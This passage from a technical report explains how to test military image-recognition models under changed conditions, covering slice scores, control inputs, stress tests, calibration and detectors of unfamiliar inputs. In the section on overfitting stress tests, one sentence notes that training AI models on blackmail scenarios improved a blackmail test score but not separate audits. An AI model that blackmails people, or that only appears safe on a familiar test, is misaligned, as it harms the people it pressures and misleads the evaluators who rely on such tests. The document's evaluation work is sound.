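
If the worst result in any tested condition is 15%, a requirement of at most 25% would be met as long as u stayed below about 12%. Planners cannot measure u in advance, but they can discuss whether a value below 12% is plausible. The calculation ignores sampling error and assumes that the snowy cases in the test resemble the snowy cases in the war. An opponent can break that assumption within the listed conditions by hiding vehicles in whatever way the detector handles worst.

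Once planners know the mission, they can compare its conditions with what the test covered. Lanus and colleagues describe a sponsor with a model trained in the desert and a mission in the Arctic. The sponsor uses the model if coverage of the mission's conditions is good enough, or another model if that one covers them better. Otherwise, the sponsor collects or synthesises data for the missing conditions and arranges human oversight whenever the system operates in them. Planners can make some of this comparison before they have any images of the new area, because they already know the landscape and the planned viewing angle. But they can compare only the factors on their list, and a list based on maps and forecasts would probably not include ocean spray on the lens.

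## Tests that show what a model relies on and where it fails

A test set that covers the right conditions can still mislead if testers report only the overall score. Suppose 950 of 1,000 test images show vehicles in clear air and 50 show them in smoke. A recogniser that gets 931 of the clear images right (98%) and 20 of the smoky ones (40%) scores 95.1% overall. After retraining, it gets 941 clear images and 10 smoky ones right. The overall score is still 95.1%, but accuracy in smoke has halved to 20%.

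Scoring each slice separately would expose this if someone has recorded which images show smoke and there are enough of them. It would not explain why the model fails in smoke, and it cannot cover a property that nobody recorded. Slice scores are one kind of stress test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses that term for evaluations of behaviour that an ordinary test score does not measure.

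### Control inputs

A control input is a test image with one source of evidence removed or replaced. If a model can still identify a vehicle after the tester hides it, as Shaya's networks could with radar images, the surroundings must contain clues to the answer.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) made control inputs from photographs in nine classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles. They hid the object, blacked out the background, or pasted the object onto a background from another photograph. The table gives some of the results for two networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Random guessing among the nine classes would score 11.1%.

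| Test images | EfficientNet-B0 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| Object hidden | 11.9% | 17.8% |
| New background from the same class | 79.7% | 82.3% |
| New background from a random class | 67.8% | 76.3% |

ResNet-50's accuracy fell 19.9 points when the objects in its test images were pasted onto random backgrounds. It fell 13.9 points even when the new background came from the same class, probably in large part because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and other artefacts. Only the remaining 6.0 points measure how much the network depended on the background matching the object, so a tester who skipped the same-class swap would have overstated that dependence threefold.

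Testers need to run both controls, hiding the object and changing the class of the background, because a background may be too weak to produce an answer by itself and still change the prediction when the object is hard to recognise. With the object hidden, EfficientNet-B0 did no better than guessing, but changing the class of the background lowered its accuracy by 11.9 points, about twice the drop for ResNet-50. A tester who ran only the first control might have concluded that the background did not affect EfficientNet-B0's predictions.

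These tests also need the right baseline for chance. If 70% of the test images show trucks, a model can score 70% by always answering "truck", so a 70% score with the vehicle hidden is no evidence of a shortcut.

The choice of new background also affects the result. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models on objects pasted onto backgrounds that ranged from closely related to unrelated. Accuracy was between 9 and 19 points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most related. A minority of backgrounds, more often scenes of human surroundings than of nature, had the opposite effect, so one unusual background is a poor test. When the researchers erased the object and filled the gap with plausible scenery, six representative models still picked the correct object from 1,000 possible answers 13.3% of the time on average.

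Control inputs test only the cues that the tester thinks to remove. Blacking out the grass around a tank leaves the tank's paint and markings in place, along with the camera noise. A tank-shaped hole would also reveal the tank's outline, which Shaya's fixed-size squares did not.

### Damage of rising severity

A perturbation test damages images in controlled steps of increasing severity, for instance with blur, artificial snow or grey bars. Plotting accuracy against severity shows whether accuracy declines gradually or collapses at some point, which a test at one severity cannot show.

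*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research institute TNO, tested models on public photographs of 18 types of military vehicle, including the T-72 and the Leopard 2. The researchers covered between 0% and 100% of each image in steps of 5%. Small, scattered patches lowered performance more than large blocks. With 80% of the image covered, one model lost 21.6 points when vertical bars hid the vehicle and 60.2 points when artificial rain did. The bars leave a few wide gaps where whole parts of a vehicle stay visible, whereas rain interrupts every part.

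They also compared three versions of one CLIP model. The first had only CLIP's general training, the second had a new final layer trained on the vehicle photographs, and the third was fine-tuned throughout. On clean images, the version with the new final layer scored 84.0% and the general version 55.6%. With artificial snow over 30% of the image, the version with the new layer fell to 43.1%, below the general version's 49.1%. They ran each test once, on roughly 500 images, so chance could account for some of the six-point difference, but such a steep fall clearly could not have been predicted from the clean score.

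A single summary of the curve can mislead as well. Van Woerden and colleagues divide the average accuracy over all severities by the accuracy on clean images, which penalises a model for starting high. Multiplying their score by the clean accuracy recovers the average:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Snow robustness score | Average accuracy over all snow levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| General training only | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30.0% |
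| New final layer | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30.2% |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 93.3% | 44.5% | 41.5% |

The general model had the best robustness score, so a buyer who saw only those scores would wrongly choose it over the fully fine-tuned model, which was at least as accurate at every level of snow.

The artificial snow in the TNO tests consisted of grey dots, which, unlike real snow, do not bury a vehicle's tracks or change the ground around it. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) examines how well artificial damage to images predicts performance in real bad weather. The researchers trained models on clear images to label every part of a street scene, then compared their scores on artificially damaged images with their scores on real photographs. The correlation between average scores on the two kinds of image was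 0.76. It was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog, and scores under artificial changes in brightness had a correlation of 0.27 with scores at night. The researchers conclude that artificial damage is a reliable proxy overall. That holds for a rough ranking of models, but a team preparing for fog would learn little from artificial fog. Even for snow, a high correlation does not mean that the artificial and real kinds reduce accuracy by the same amount.

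Image generators can produce more realistic weather. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used one to add snow and other changes gradually to the same scene, and tested more than 40 classifiers. The ranking of the models changed with both the type and the severity of the change. The benchmark also records each image's failure point, the lowest severity at which the model gets it wrong. The spread of these points is more useful to a military user than an average, because it suggests how much snow should prompt a switch to human analysts. Generators also introduce errors, because heavy editing can erase the object. The benchmark's filter for such images caught 88% of them and wrongly discarded 12% of the good ones.

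### Changes that should not matter

In a test of expected relations, the tester changes inputs in ways that should not affect the correct answer and counts how often the model's answer changes. For example, a model should give the same answer for an overhead photograph of a truck and its mirror image. The test needs no labels, so testers can run it on operational images that nobody has had time to identify.

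Comparing a model's answers before and after each photograph is mirrored reveals instability that accuracy doesn't measure. If the model is right on 900 of 1,000 photographs both times, it may have changed its answer on anywhere from none to 200 of them, because the 100 errors may fall on different photographs each time.

The tester has to be sure the change is irrelevant to the correct answer. Mirroring a chest X-ray moves the heart to the wrong side, so a change in the model's output might be correct. Testers also need to measure accuracy, because a model that labels every image "truck" passes every test of this kind.

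Changing only the sensor is more useful than mirroring but harder to do. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to redraw a chest X-ray as if another manufacturer's scanner had taken it, while largely preserving the patient's anatomy. They compared the change in performance on these images with the change on real images from that scanner. Across 18 combinations of model and scanner, the two changes had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for a change in sharpness, the best of five simple perturbations. For mammograms, the correlation was 0.69, and the generated images understated the drop in performance on one scanner in particular.

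Nine models moved to a scanner where performance fell, and nine moved to one where it rose. The generated images predicted the right direction every time, which is enough by itself to produce a high correlation like the 0.93 reported. The rank correlation was only 0.49, slightly below the 0.53 expected from a test that gets every direction right but orders the nine models in each group at random. The method therefore seems good at predicting whether a change of scanner will do harm, but the result is no evidence that it can identify which model's performance will fall most. The generator also needs images from the new scanner, but not diagnoses for them. An army could use the same approach for a new camera once it has some footage, but not for a sensor it has never operated.

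### Searching for slices that nobody labelled

Testers cannot score a slice separately if no record shows which cases belong to it. Hospitals may not record which X-rays of a collapsed lung show a chest tube, so testers cannot measure the model's accuracy on patients without one. Slice discovery searches the test results for such groups.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) first turns each test image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that images with similar content have similar lists. It uses a model such as CLIP, which can also turn phrases into embeddings of the same kind. It then groups images that have similar embeddings, the same correct label and the same prediction. This might separate empty skies that the classifier mistook for birds from other pictures of sky. Finally, it describes each group with the phrase whose embedding is closest.

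Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems where they already knew which slices of the data the model failed on. Domino found 36% of those slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced the exact name of the slice in 35% of the problems. Because it missed most of the slices, if Domino finds no failures in snow, that is only weak evidence that a model works in snow.

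A model may do badly on a slice because such cases are rare in the training data, because it relies on a shortcut that fails there, or because many of the labels are wrong. Finding the slice does not show which cause applies. More images will usually help if the cases are rare, but not if the labels are wrong.

Domino's groups can be hard to interpret, and it was designed for whole images, not for the individual objects that a detector has to find. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a written hypothesis, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and checks whether errors become more common as objects fit it better. On the paper's own benchmark for object detectors, an average of 73% of the ten best matches for each group were correct, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that descriptions of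 these groups usually come from a second model, which has no access to the tested model's reasoning. Their method explains errors using the tested model's own intermediate concepts, but it works only for models built to predict named concepts before making a final prediction.

### Slice discovery on military vehicles

In September 2026, TNO tested whether a method based on Domino could speed up the checking of military recognisers. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe five steps:

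1. Run the classifier on the test images and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Use a version of CLIP to turn each image into an embedding.
3. Subtract the average embedding of the image's class. An embedding mostly reflects the main object, so subtracting the average T-72 from a picture of a T-72 in snow should leave mostly the snow.
4. Compress the remainders to ten numbers each and group the ones that are close together.
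5. Show ten images from each group to a language model that accepts images, and ask for up to five words on what they have in common.

The first test of the method used 887 photographs of dogs, which are far more common than military vehicles in CLIP's training data. The classifier was right on 90% of them. The method found nine groups, including puppies, dogs on furniture and dogs in snow, but left 53% of the images ungrouped. The classifier was right on only 71% of the images in one group of 14, described as having cluttered backgrounds and low resolution or blur.

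The errors in that group may reflect a real weakness or bad luck. The model got four of the 14 images wrong, and a model that is right 90% of the time will make at least four errors on 14 images about 4% of the time. Among nine groups of that size, the chance of at least one such result is about one in three. A tester should treat an apparent weakness like this as a hypothesis, collect new images that fit the group's description and score the model on those.

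The method did better with failures the researchers had planted. They damaged the dog pictures with artificial snow, rain, blur and two kinds of blackout, which cut the classifier's accuracy to 38%. The method then sorted nearly all the images by type of damage, although it grouped snow with rain, and blur with one kind of blackout.

Military images were harder. Alblas and colleagues took 289 pictures of vehicles from three public videos filmed in Ukraine. The classifier, a CLIP model without fine-tuning, scored 81% on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. The groups largely matched the three videos. One group of 57 images, on which the classifier scored 44%, came almost entirely from the second video. Its description, "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", omits the obvious problem, the video's poor quality. The researchers acknowledge that sorting the results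 by file name would have revealed as much.

When the researchers pooled 2,197 images from three military collections, most of the 22 groups contained images from only one collection. They suggest this happened because CLIP has probably learned less about military vehicles than about dogs, and because the vehicles appeared in much less varied surroundings. If every T-72 in a collection stands in snow, the average T-72 embedding includes the snow, so the third step subtracts the condition that the tester is looking for. Using the same CLIP model as both the classifier and the source of the embeddings may also have weakened the Ukraine test, because details that the model cannot represent would be missing from both.

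Alblas and colleagues conclude that such methods are "not yet suitable to fully automate" the checking of AI models and are most useful for helping human analysts decide where to look. The results support this. A tester should first compare scores by video, date, sensor and place, which takes almost no effort, and then use slice discovery for the errors that these factors do not explain.

### Copies that tie on the test and differ in use

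The tests so far vary the inputs to a fixed model, but D'Amour and colleagues varied the model and kept the inputs fixed. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the same images with the same settings, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting parameters. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. With that spread, the best of ten copies would typically beat the worst by about 7 points. It was almost impossible to predict from the scores on ordinary images which copies would do better on pixelated ones.

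D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that many different solutions fit the training data and pass the ordinary test, and which one the developers get depends on chance. They also found it in medical models, where ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. The smaller number of those images did not easily explain the extra variation.

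A developer can check for this by training several copies that differ only in their random seed, confirming that their ordinary scores match, and running the same stress tests on all of them. If the stress scores vary much more than sampling error would explain, the ordinary score cannot distinguish a good copy from a bad one. If retraining the whole model would cost too much, the developer can repeat only the fine-tuning, as D'Amour and colleagues did with the eye model. This matters for any system that developers retrain often, as Maven's did, because one version passing a stress test does not show that the next would pass, even if both have the same ordinary score.

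Agreement between copies is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all of them may have learned the same shortcut.

Choosing the copy with the best stress score is unreliable. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured the share of images for which a mathematical proof guarantees that no sufficiently small change can alter the model's answer. For networks that read handwritten digits, copies that did well on one test set also did well on a second, with correlations of at least 96.6%. For networks trained on the Mars Frost collection, the correlation was weak in the case shown, so copies that did well on the first set had little advantage on the second. A developer who picks a copy this way needs a second stress test to confirm the choice. Variation between copies also makes it harder to compare suppliers' models. *Accounting for Underspecification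 in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that this variation raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model beats another.

### Heat maps

Developers often check for shortcuts with a saliency map, a heat map that highlights the pixels that supposedly influenced an answer most. If the highlighted pixels are on the tank and not the grass, the model appears to be using the right evidence.

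Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random values, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned was left. A map that explains the network should change completely. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. Because objects have clear outlines, such a map will highlight an object such as a tank whether or not the network uses it. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the test.

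Yona and Greenfeld (2021) dispute part of this in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They argue that the tasks in the original experiments may have caused some of the failures, and they get different results on simple tasks of their own. Their criticism weakens the case against particular methods but does not show that the maps are reliable, and they consider how to evaluate heat maps an unsolved problem.

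Even an accurate heat map shows only where the evidence lies. If it highlights a tank's hull, the model could be recognising the hull's shape or the paint that one army uses. People also tend to see what they expect in heat maps. The maps are most useful for suggesting control inputs. If one highlights the grass, for example, the tester can replace the grass and measure how far accuracy falls.

### Overfitting the stress tests

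Evidence shows that developers tune their models to whatever stress tests the buyer uses. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, examined training methods that had improved results on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs damaged in 15 ways. They then built a new benchmark from types of damage that looked as different as possible from the original 15 but were equally hard for an ordinary model.

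With ordinary training, the error rate was about 58% on both benchmarks. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to patches of the training images, cut it to 49.3% on ImageNet-C but only to 56.6% on the new benchmark, so most of the gain disappeared. AugMix, which combines many kinds of image change, had almost the same error rate on ImageNet-C, 49.2%, but kept more of its gain on the new benchmark, with 52.4%. Training on damage that looked similar to ImageNet-C's was enough to improve the score on that benchmark, even though the developers had not simply trained on the test. AugMix's training, for example, leaves out ImageNet-C's own types of damage. Similarly, Anthropic's training on blackmail scenarios improved results on its blackmail test but not on separate audits.

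Stress tests are still useful despite this objection. If a detector will be used in snow, its developers should train it on snowy images, and a better score on new snowy images is then a real improvement. But that score is no longer evidence of how well the detector will handle fog or dust. Mintun and colleagues recommend that developers split types of damage as they already split images, using some types for development and holding back dissimilar ones for the final test. Testing on new photographs with the same 15 kinds of damage would not be enough. Evaluators can apply the same rule to backgrounds and sensors.

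## Confidence scores and detection of unfamiliar inputs

Testers cannot cover every condition in advance, so it would help if a model could warn users when its answers become unreliable. Most recognisers attach a confidence score to each answer, a number between 0 and 1 that should be the probability that the answer is right. These scores can be very misleading, as an Air Force test described in 2021 showed.

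Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, said that an experimental target-recognition program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. He said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data. Air and Space Forces Magazine listed the story in *Ukraine defense* (13 December 2021), a daily news digest.

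In *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson puts the program's confidence in its own answers at 90% when only 25% of them were right. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. Readers often mistake the 90% for the program's accuracy before the change, which nobody has published.

Simpson's remarks are the only public record of the test. They do not include the number of images, the type of model or the rule for counting an answer as correct. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so readers cannot tell from the remarks which change caused the poor performance.

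### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences:

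ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the number of answers across all bins, acc_b is the share of answers in bin b that are correct, and conf_b is the average confidence of all answers in bin b.

If the Air Force program's average confidence was 90%, the overall gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was at least that large, because overconfidence in one bin and underconfidence in another cancel in the overall gap but not in the ECE. If the program was overconfident in every bin, its ECE was exactly 0.65. An analyst who trusted the scores would have expected about 10 wrong answers in every 100, but 75 were wrong.

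*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that the ECE depends on how the tester draws the bins and can be substantially biased. Small samples inflate it, so with ten answers in a bin at 90% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated model will show an average gap of about 7 points by chance. A useless model can also get a perfect score. If 70% of the test images show trucks, a model that answers "truck, 70%" every time has an ECE of zero. Testers often report the Brier score as well, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the right answers, because it penalises a model that cannot tell one image from another.

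### Why calibration does not carry over

Developers can often correct overconfidence after training. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. With two classes and T = 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%. Developers choose the T that best fits held-out development data. The top answer never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

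The chosen T is right only for the mix of inputs in that data. Suppose a model's confidence is 90% on both desert and jungle images, but it is right on 92% of the desert images and 42% of the jungle ones. If 96% of the development images show desert, the model is right 90% of the time overall and looks perfectly calibrated. If 90% of the operational images show jungle, it is right 47% of the time, but its confidence is still 90%. No adjustment to the confidence score alone can fix this, because the score is the same for both kinds of image.

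A developer who had some jungle images could give them more weight and recalibrate. This works under covariate shift if the development data contain every kind of input that occurs in operation. The Air Force program's developers could not have used this method to correct for images taken from almost directly above if they had no such images in their data.

### Confidence under cloud and on new scanners

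Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 pretrained image models on overhead images. They trained a new final layer for each of four classification tasks, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. On clean images, the models averaged 84% accuracy, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.04. Average accuracy fell to 34% at the third of five cloud levels and to 15% at the fifth, where the models' ECEs ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. When the models were miscalibrated, they were almost always overconfident.

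At the highest level, cloud covers the whole image, so low accuracy is partly unavoidable. The main failure is high confidence, since a well-calibrated model would have low confidence when so little is visible.

Temperature scaling did not help. Lehmann and colleagues fitted the temperature on 400 clean images, as a developer without cloudy images would have to. At the middle cloud level, the average ECE of the models pretrained on satellite or aerial images rose from 0.400 to 0.403. Models pretrained on ordinary photographs were less overconfident, with an ECE of 0.241 before scaling and 0.251 after. The specialised models had the larger ECE at every level of all three kinds of damage, although a buyer might expect them to be safer. Their internal features changed less as the images got worse, which may have kept their confidence high, but this is a correlation across a small number of models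 that also differ in size and design.

Operators can use confidence scores to send the least certain cases to a human analyst. Setting aside the least confident 10% of answers raised the accuracy of the rest on clean images, but this benefit shrank to nothing as the cloud thickened, because many wrong answers had high scores.

Other recent studies also found that recalibration works less well as conditions move away from the development data. In *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026), calibration error rose with the severity of image damage for every method tested, including the paper's own. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that under severe shifts, recalibrated models could be worse calibrated than the originals.

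Some methods make confidence scores more reliable on unfamiliar data. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as new hospital scanners and new locations for wildlife cameras. Models fine-tuned from large general-purpose ones were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and averaging the outputs of several models helped further. For a single model, adding a few unrelated pictures of textures to the recalibration data helped most. Methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data.

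Lehmann and colleagues gained less from averaging, but they averaged five copies of only the final layer. The copies shared all their internal features, so they were likely to make similar mistakes.

### Three kinds of detector

A separate approach is to ask whether the input itself is unfamiliar. An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a familiarity score, and the system withholds its answer or alerts an operator when the score is below a threshold. Most detectors for image classifiers use one of three signals:

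- **Output confidence.** The score is the probability that the model gives its top answer, or a similar quantity.
- **Distance in the model's internal features.** The network turns each image into a list of numbers before choosing a label. The detector measures how far the list for a new image lies from those of the training images, often with the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how widely each feature normally varies.
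- **Disagreement among models.** The developer trains several models on the same data, and the detector flags inputs on which their answers differ.

Testers usually score a detector by its AUC, the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a random foreign one. They also report the share of foreign inputs that pass when the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs through. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, applied confidence-type detectors to 14 ImageNet models. On average, over 60% of foreign images passed at the 95% threshold. At that rate, if 10 of 1,000 images were foreign, the detector would catch at most four of them and raise about 50 false alarms.

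Li and colleagues argue that better scoring formulas cannot make output confidence a reliable way to detect unfamiliar inputs. Confidence measures doubt about which known label to choose, not about whether any of them applies. A familiar photograph of a dog and a chair may get a low score because both labels fit. A model trained only on cats and dogs may give an aircraft a high score if the aircraft happens to have a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs.

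Feature distance fails when the network never learned the features that set unfamiliar inputs apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so the features of the two animals overlapped, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Disagreement between models becomes a weaker signal with more training data, because the models agree more closely everywhere, including on inputs unlike any they were trained on.

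Performance improved slowly as models and their training data grew. Even the largest model tested, trained on images from across the internet, produced overlapping features for familiar images and a difficult set of unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues estimate that no detector using those features could reach an AUC of 0.95 on that set.

### Near-misses and wholly foreign inputs

The dog example shows why near-misses are usually hard to detect. An unknown tank has tracks, a hull and a turret, so it produces much the same features as the tanks a recogniser was trained on. The details that set it apart may be ones the network did not need to learn. Random noise has none of these features, so it should be easy to detect.

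*A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Inkawhich, 2023) tested this for the Air Force Research Laboratory on MSTAR radar images. Each classifier was trained on seven of the ten vehicle types, with 25 images per type, and the other three types served as unfamiliar but similar inputs. The detector used the classifier's output confidence. One version of the classifier had ordinary training. The other had outlier training, which also trained it to give low-confidence outputs for about 100,000 other radar images, mostly of ships. The table gives the AUC as a percentage, where 50% is equivalent to guessing.

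| Unfamiliar input | Ordinary training | With outlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Three held-out vehicle types | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Simulated radar targets, grass background | 52.5% | 87.2% |
| Simulated radar targets, road background | 68.3% | 97.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2% | 95.8% |
| Random noise | 21.3% | 99.5% |

The held-out vehicles were the hardest to detect with outlier training, as expected, but the order reversed without it. The classifier trained without outliers was more confident about random noise than about a real, familiar vehicle in almost four out of five comparisons. Inkawhich calls this surprising and does not explain it. Testers cannot assume that a detector that catches unknown tanks will also catch a broken sensor.

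Outlier training improved the detection of unknown vehicles by only 2.3 points, probably because ships differ from tanks in other ways than one tank differs from another. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, it also cut accuracy by more than 10% on images that were altered but still recognisable. A recogniser trained to assign low confidence to anything unusual may also assign low confidence to a tank in snow, which its users want it to recognise.

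### Unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a survey by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), criticises researchers who treat "unfamiliar" and "unsafe" as the same thing. In one example, a robot has learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling may trigger its detector for unfamiliar inputs, although the colour doesn't affect where the robot can safely drive. A detector that raises many such alarms will slow the system down and lose its operators' trust.

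The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Hodge and colleagues distinguish inputs outside a system's stated operating conditions from inputs within those conditions that the model never learned properly. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese road sign belongs to the first group and a rare European sign to the second. A location check would catch the Chinese sign but miss the rare European one, because the car is still in Europe.

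The Air Force's change of sensor and angle was simpler to detect because the operators knew about it. A rule that compared each image's sensor type and viewing angle with those in the training data would have raised an alarm without analyzing the image itself. Developers should install such rules first and use learned detectors for unrecorded changes, such as haze or a new paint scheme.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

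Even if a detector shows that conditions have changed, a commander still needs to know how accurate the model now is. Labelling operational images takes time, and sometimes nobody knows the right answers. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a simple estimate called average thresholded confidence:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled validation data.
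2. Find the confidence threshold that puts the same share of validation answers below it.
3. Count the share of unlabelled operational answers below that threshold, and take it as the estimated error rate.

Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 validation images and wrong on 100. The developer ranks the answers by confidence and finds that the lowest 100 are those below 0.62. In operation, 300 of 1,000 unlabelled images score below 0.62, so the developer estimates the accuracy at 70%. The estimate is accurate as long as the number of answers below the threshold still matches the number of wrong answers, even if they are not the same answers.

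The method's accuracy estimates were often close. On new versions of ImageNet, they were off by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for an estimate that used only average confidence. On satellite images from later years and other regions, the method was off by 2.7 points and average confidence by 12.8. The method did worse when the new photographs showed unfamiliar varieties of a known class, with average errors between 10 and 20 points across four datasets.

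This method would probably have misled the Air Force. Suppose the program's threshold had also been 0.62. Its average confidence was about 0.90 and no score can exceed 1, so at most 26% of its answers could have scored below 0.62. The method would have estimated an accuracy of at least 74%, but the true accuracy was 25%. An estimate of 25% would have required a threshold of about 0.87 or higher, with three-quarters of the scores below it. The method relies on confidence falling as accuracy falls, and Simpson complained that it had not.

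Garg and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind can work for every shift. Labelled development data and unlabelled operational data cannot determine a model's operational accuracy without further assumptions about the correct labels in operation. Suppose 300 of 1,000 operational images show wrecked tanks, the model labels all 300 "tank", and its other 700 answers are right. Its accuracy is 100% if wrecks count as tanks and 70% if they do not. The images and confidence scores are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only those must give the same estimate, which will be wrong in at least one case.

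Assuming covariate shift or label shift can make it possible to estimate the error rate from unlabeled data, but the same data may fit both assumptions and give a different error rate under each. A few labels provide much stronger evidence. If the Air Force program had been right 90% of the time, it would have had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting 10 or fewer of 20 independent images right. At 25% accuracy, it would have got about five right.

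### Shifts that change the decision

Some changes in the data matter to nobody. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, developed a test called RADAR that raises an alarm only if a decision made under the old conditions is no longer good enough. It estimates the gap

expected cost of the current decision − lowest expected cost of any available decision

with both costs measured under the new conditions, and tests whether the gap exceeds a tolerance set in advance. The planners' priorities may be unwritten, so RADAR first infers the weights that would make the original decision the best one on the old data. It then uses half of the new data to find a better decision and the other half to compare the two.

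In one experiment, the decision was how to divide storage capacity among clothing, footwear and accessories, with a picture for each item demanded. Zheng and colleagues first changed the kinds of clothing in the pictures but kept clothing's share of demand the same, so the best division did not change. At the largest such change reported, a standard test for any change in the data raised an alarm in all 50 runs, while RADAR raised one in 6%, close to the 5% expected by chance. When they changed the shares themselves, RADAR raised an alarm in 68% of runs and the standard test in 66%. A test that tracked only the cost of the current decision raised one in 4%, because changing the shares moved the best division without much affecting the cost of the old one.

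Zheng and colleagues also applied RADAR to the police zones that Atlanta used from December 2011 to March 2019. A standard test raised an alarm at every check, while RADAR first raised one in June 2016. The new zones introduced in 2019 cut workload imbalance by 43%. This retrospective study of one city shows that the alarm was plausible, but it provides little evidence of how often such alarms are right.

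A military planner could use this kind of test to decide when to redraw drone patrol routes. It is less suitable for deciding whether to trust a recogniser. If snow makes every available model miss 60% of vehicles, the gap between the current model and the best available one is zero, even though the current model's performance may be unacceptable. The form of the cost function must also be known, and Zheng and colleagues warn that the absence of an alarm is inconclusive.

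### Testing the detector

A detector is also a model fitted to limited data, so it can fail in the same ways as the recogniser it monitors. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, rather than asking for a "robust" detector. They add that missed detections matter more for safety than a high AUC.

The requirement should also count the recogniser's errors that the detector misses. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 8% of right ones. On 1,000 familiar images with 90% accuracy, it flags 152 answers and leaves 848, of which 20 are wrong, or about 2%. If accuracy falls to 25% and the detector's flagging rates stay the same, it flags 620 and leaves 380, of which 150 are wrong, or 39%. Operators should therefore not rely on unflagged answers after such a shift. The jump in flagged images from 15%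 to 62% is a better warning than any single flag, and the test should check that this jump triggers a halt.

The test set needs unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data, such as vehicle types left out of training, and inputs that are very different from it, such as the output of a faulty sensor. It also needs inputs with harmless changes that should not cause an alarm. Testers should run the detector on the hardware it will use in service, since Hodge and colleagues found that few papers report running times and even fewer consider the worst case.

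Developers will tune a detector to whatever unfamiliar inputs they have, so testers should hold back whole kinds of change, as they would for stress tests. They might keep new sensors and steep angles for the final test. Labelled images from a steep angle would also show how badly the recogniser does there, and developers could then retrain it. The detector's result on those images still helps estimate how it will handle a change its developers did not foresee. One held-back change is too few to generalise from, so testers should repeat the exercise with several and report the worst result.

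## Field trials, independent testers and the decision to deploy

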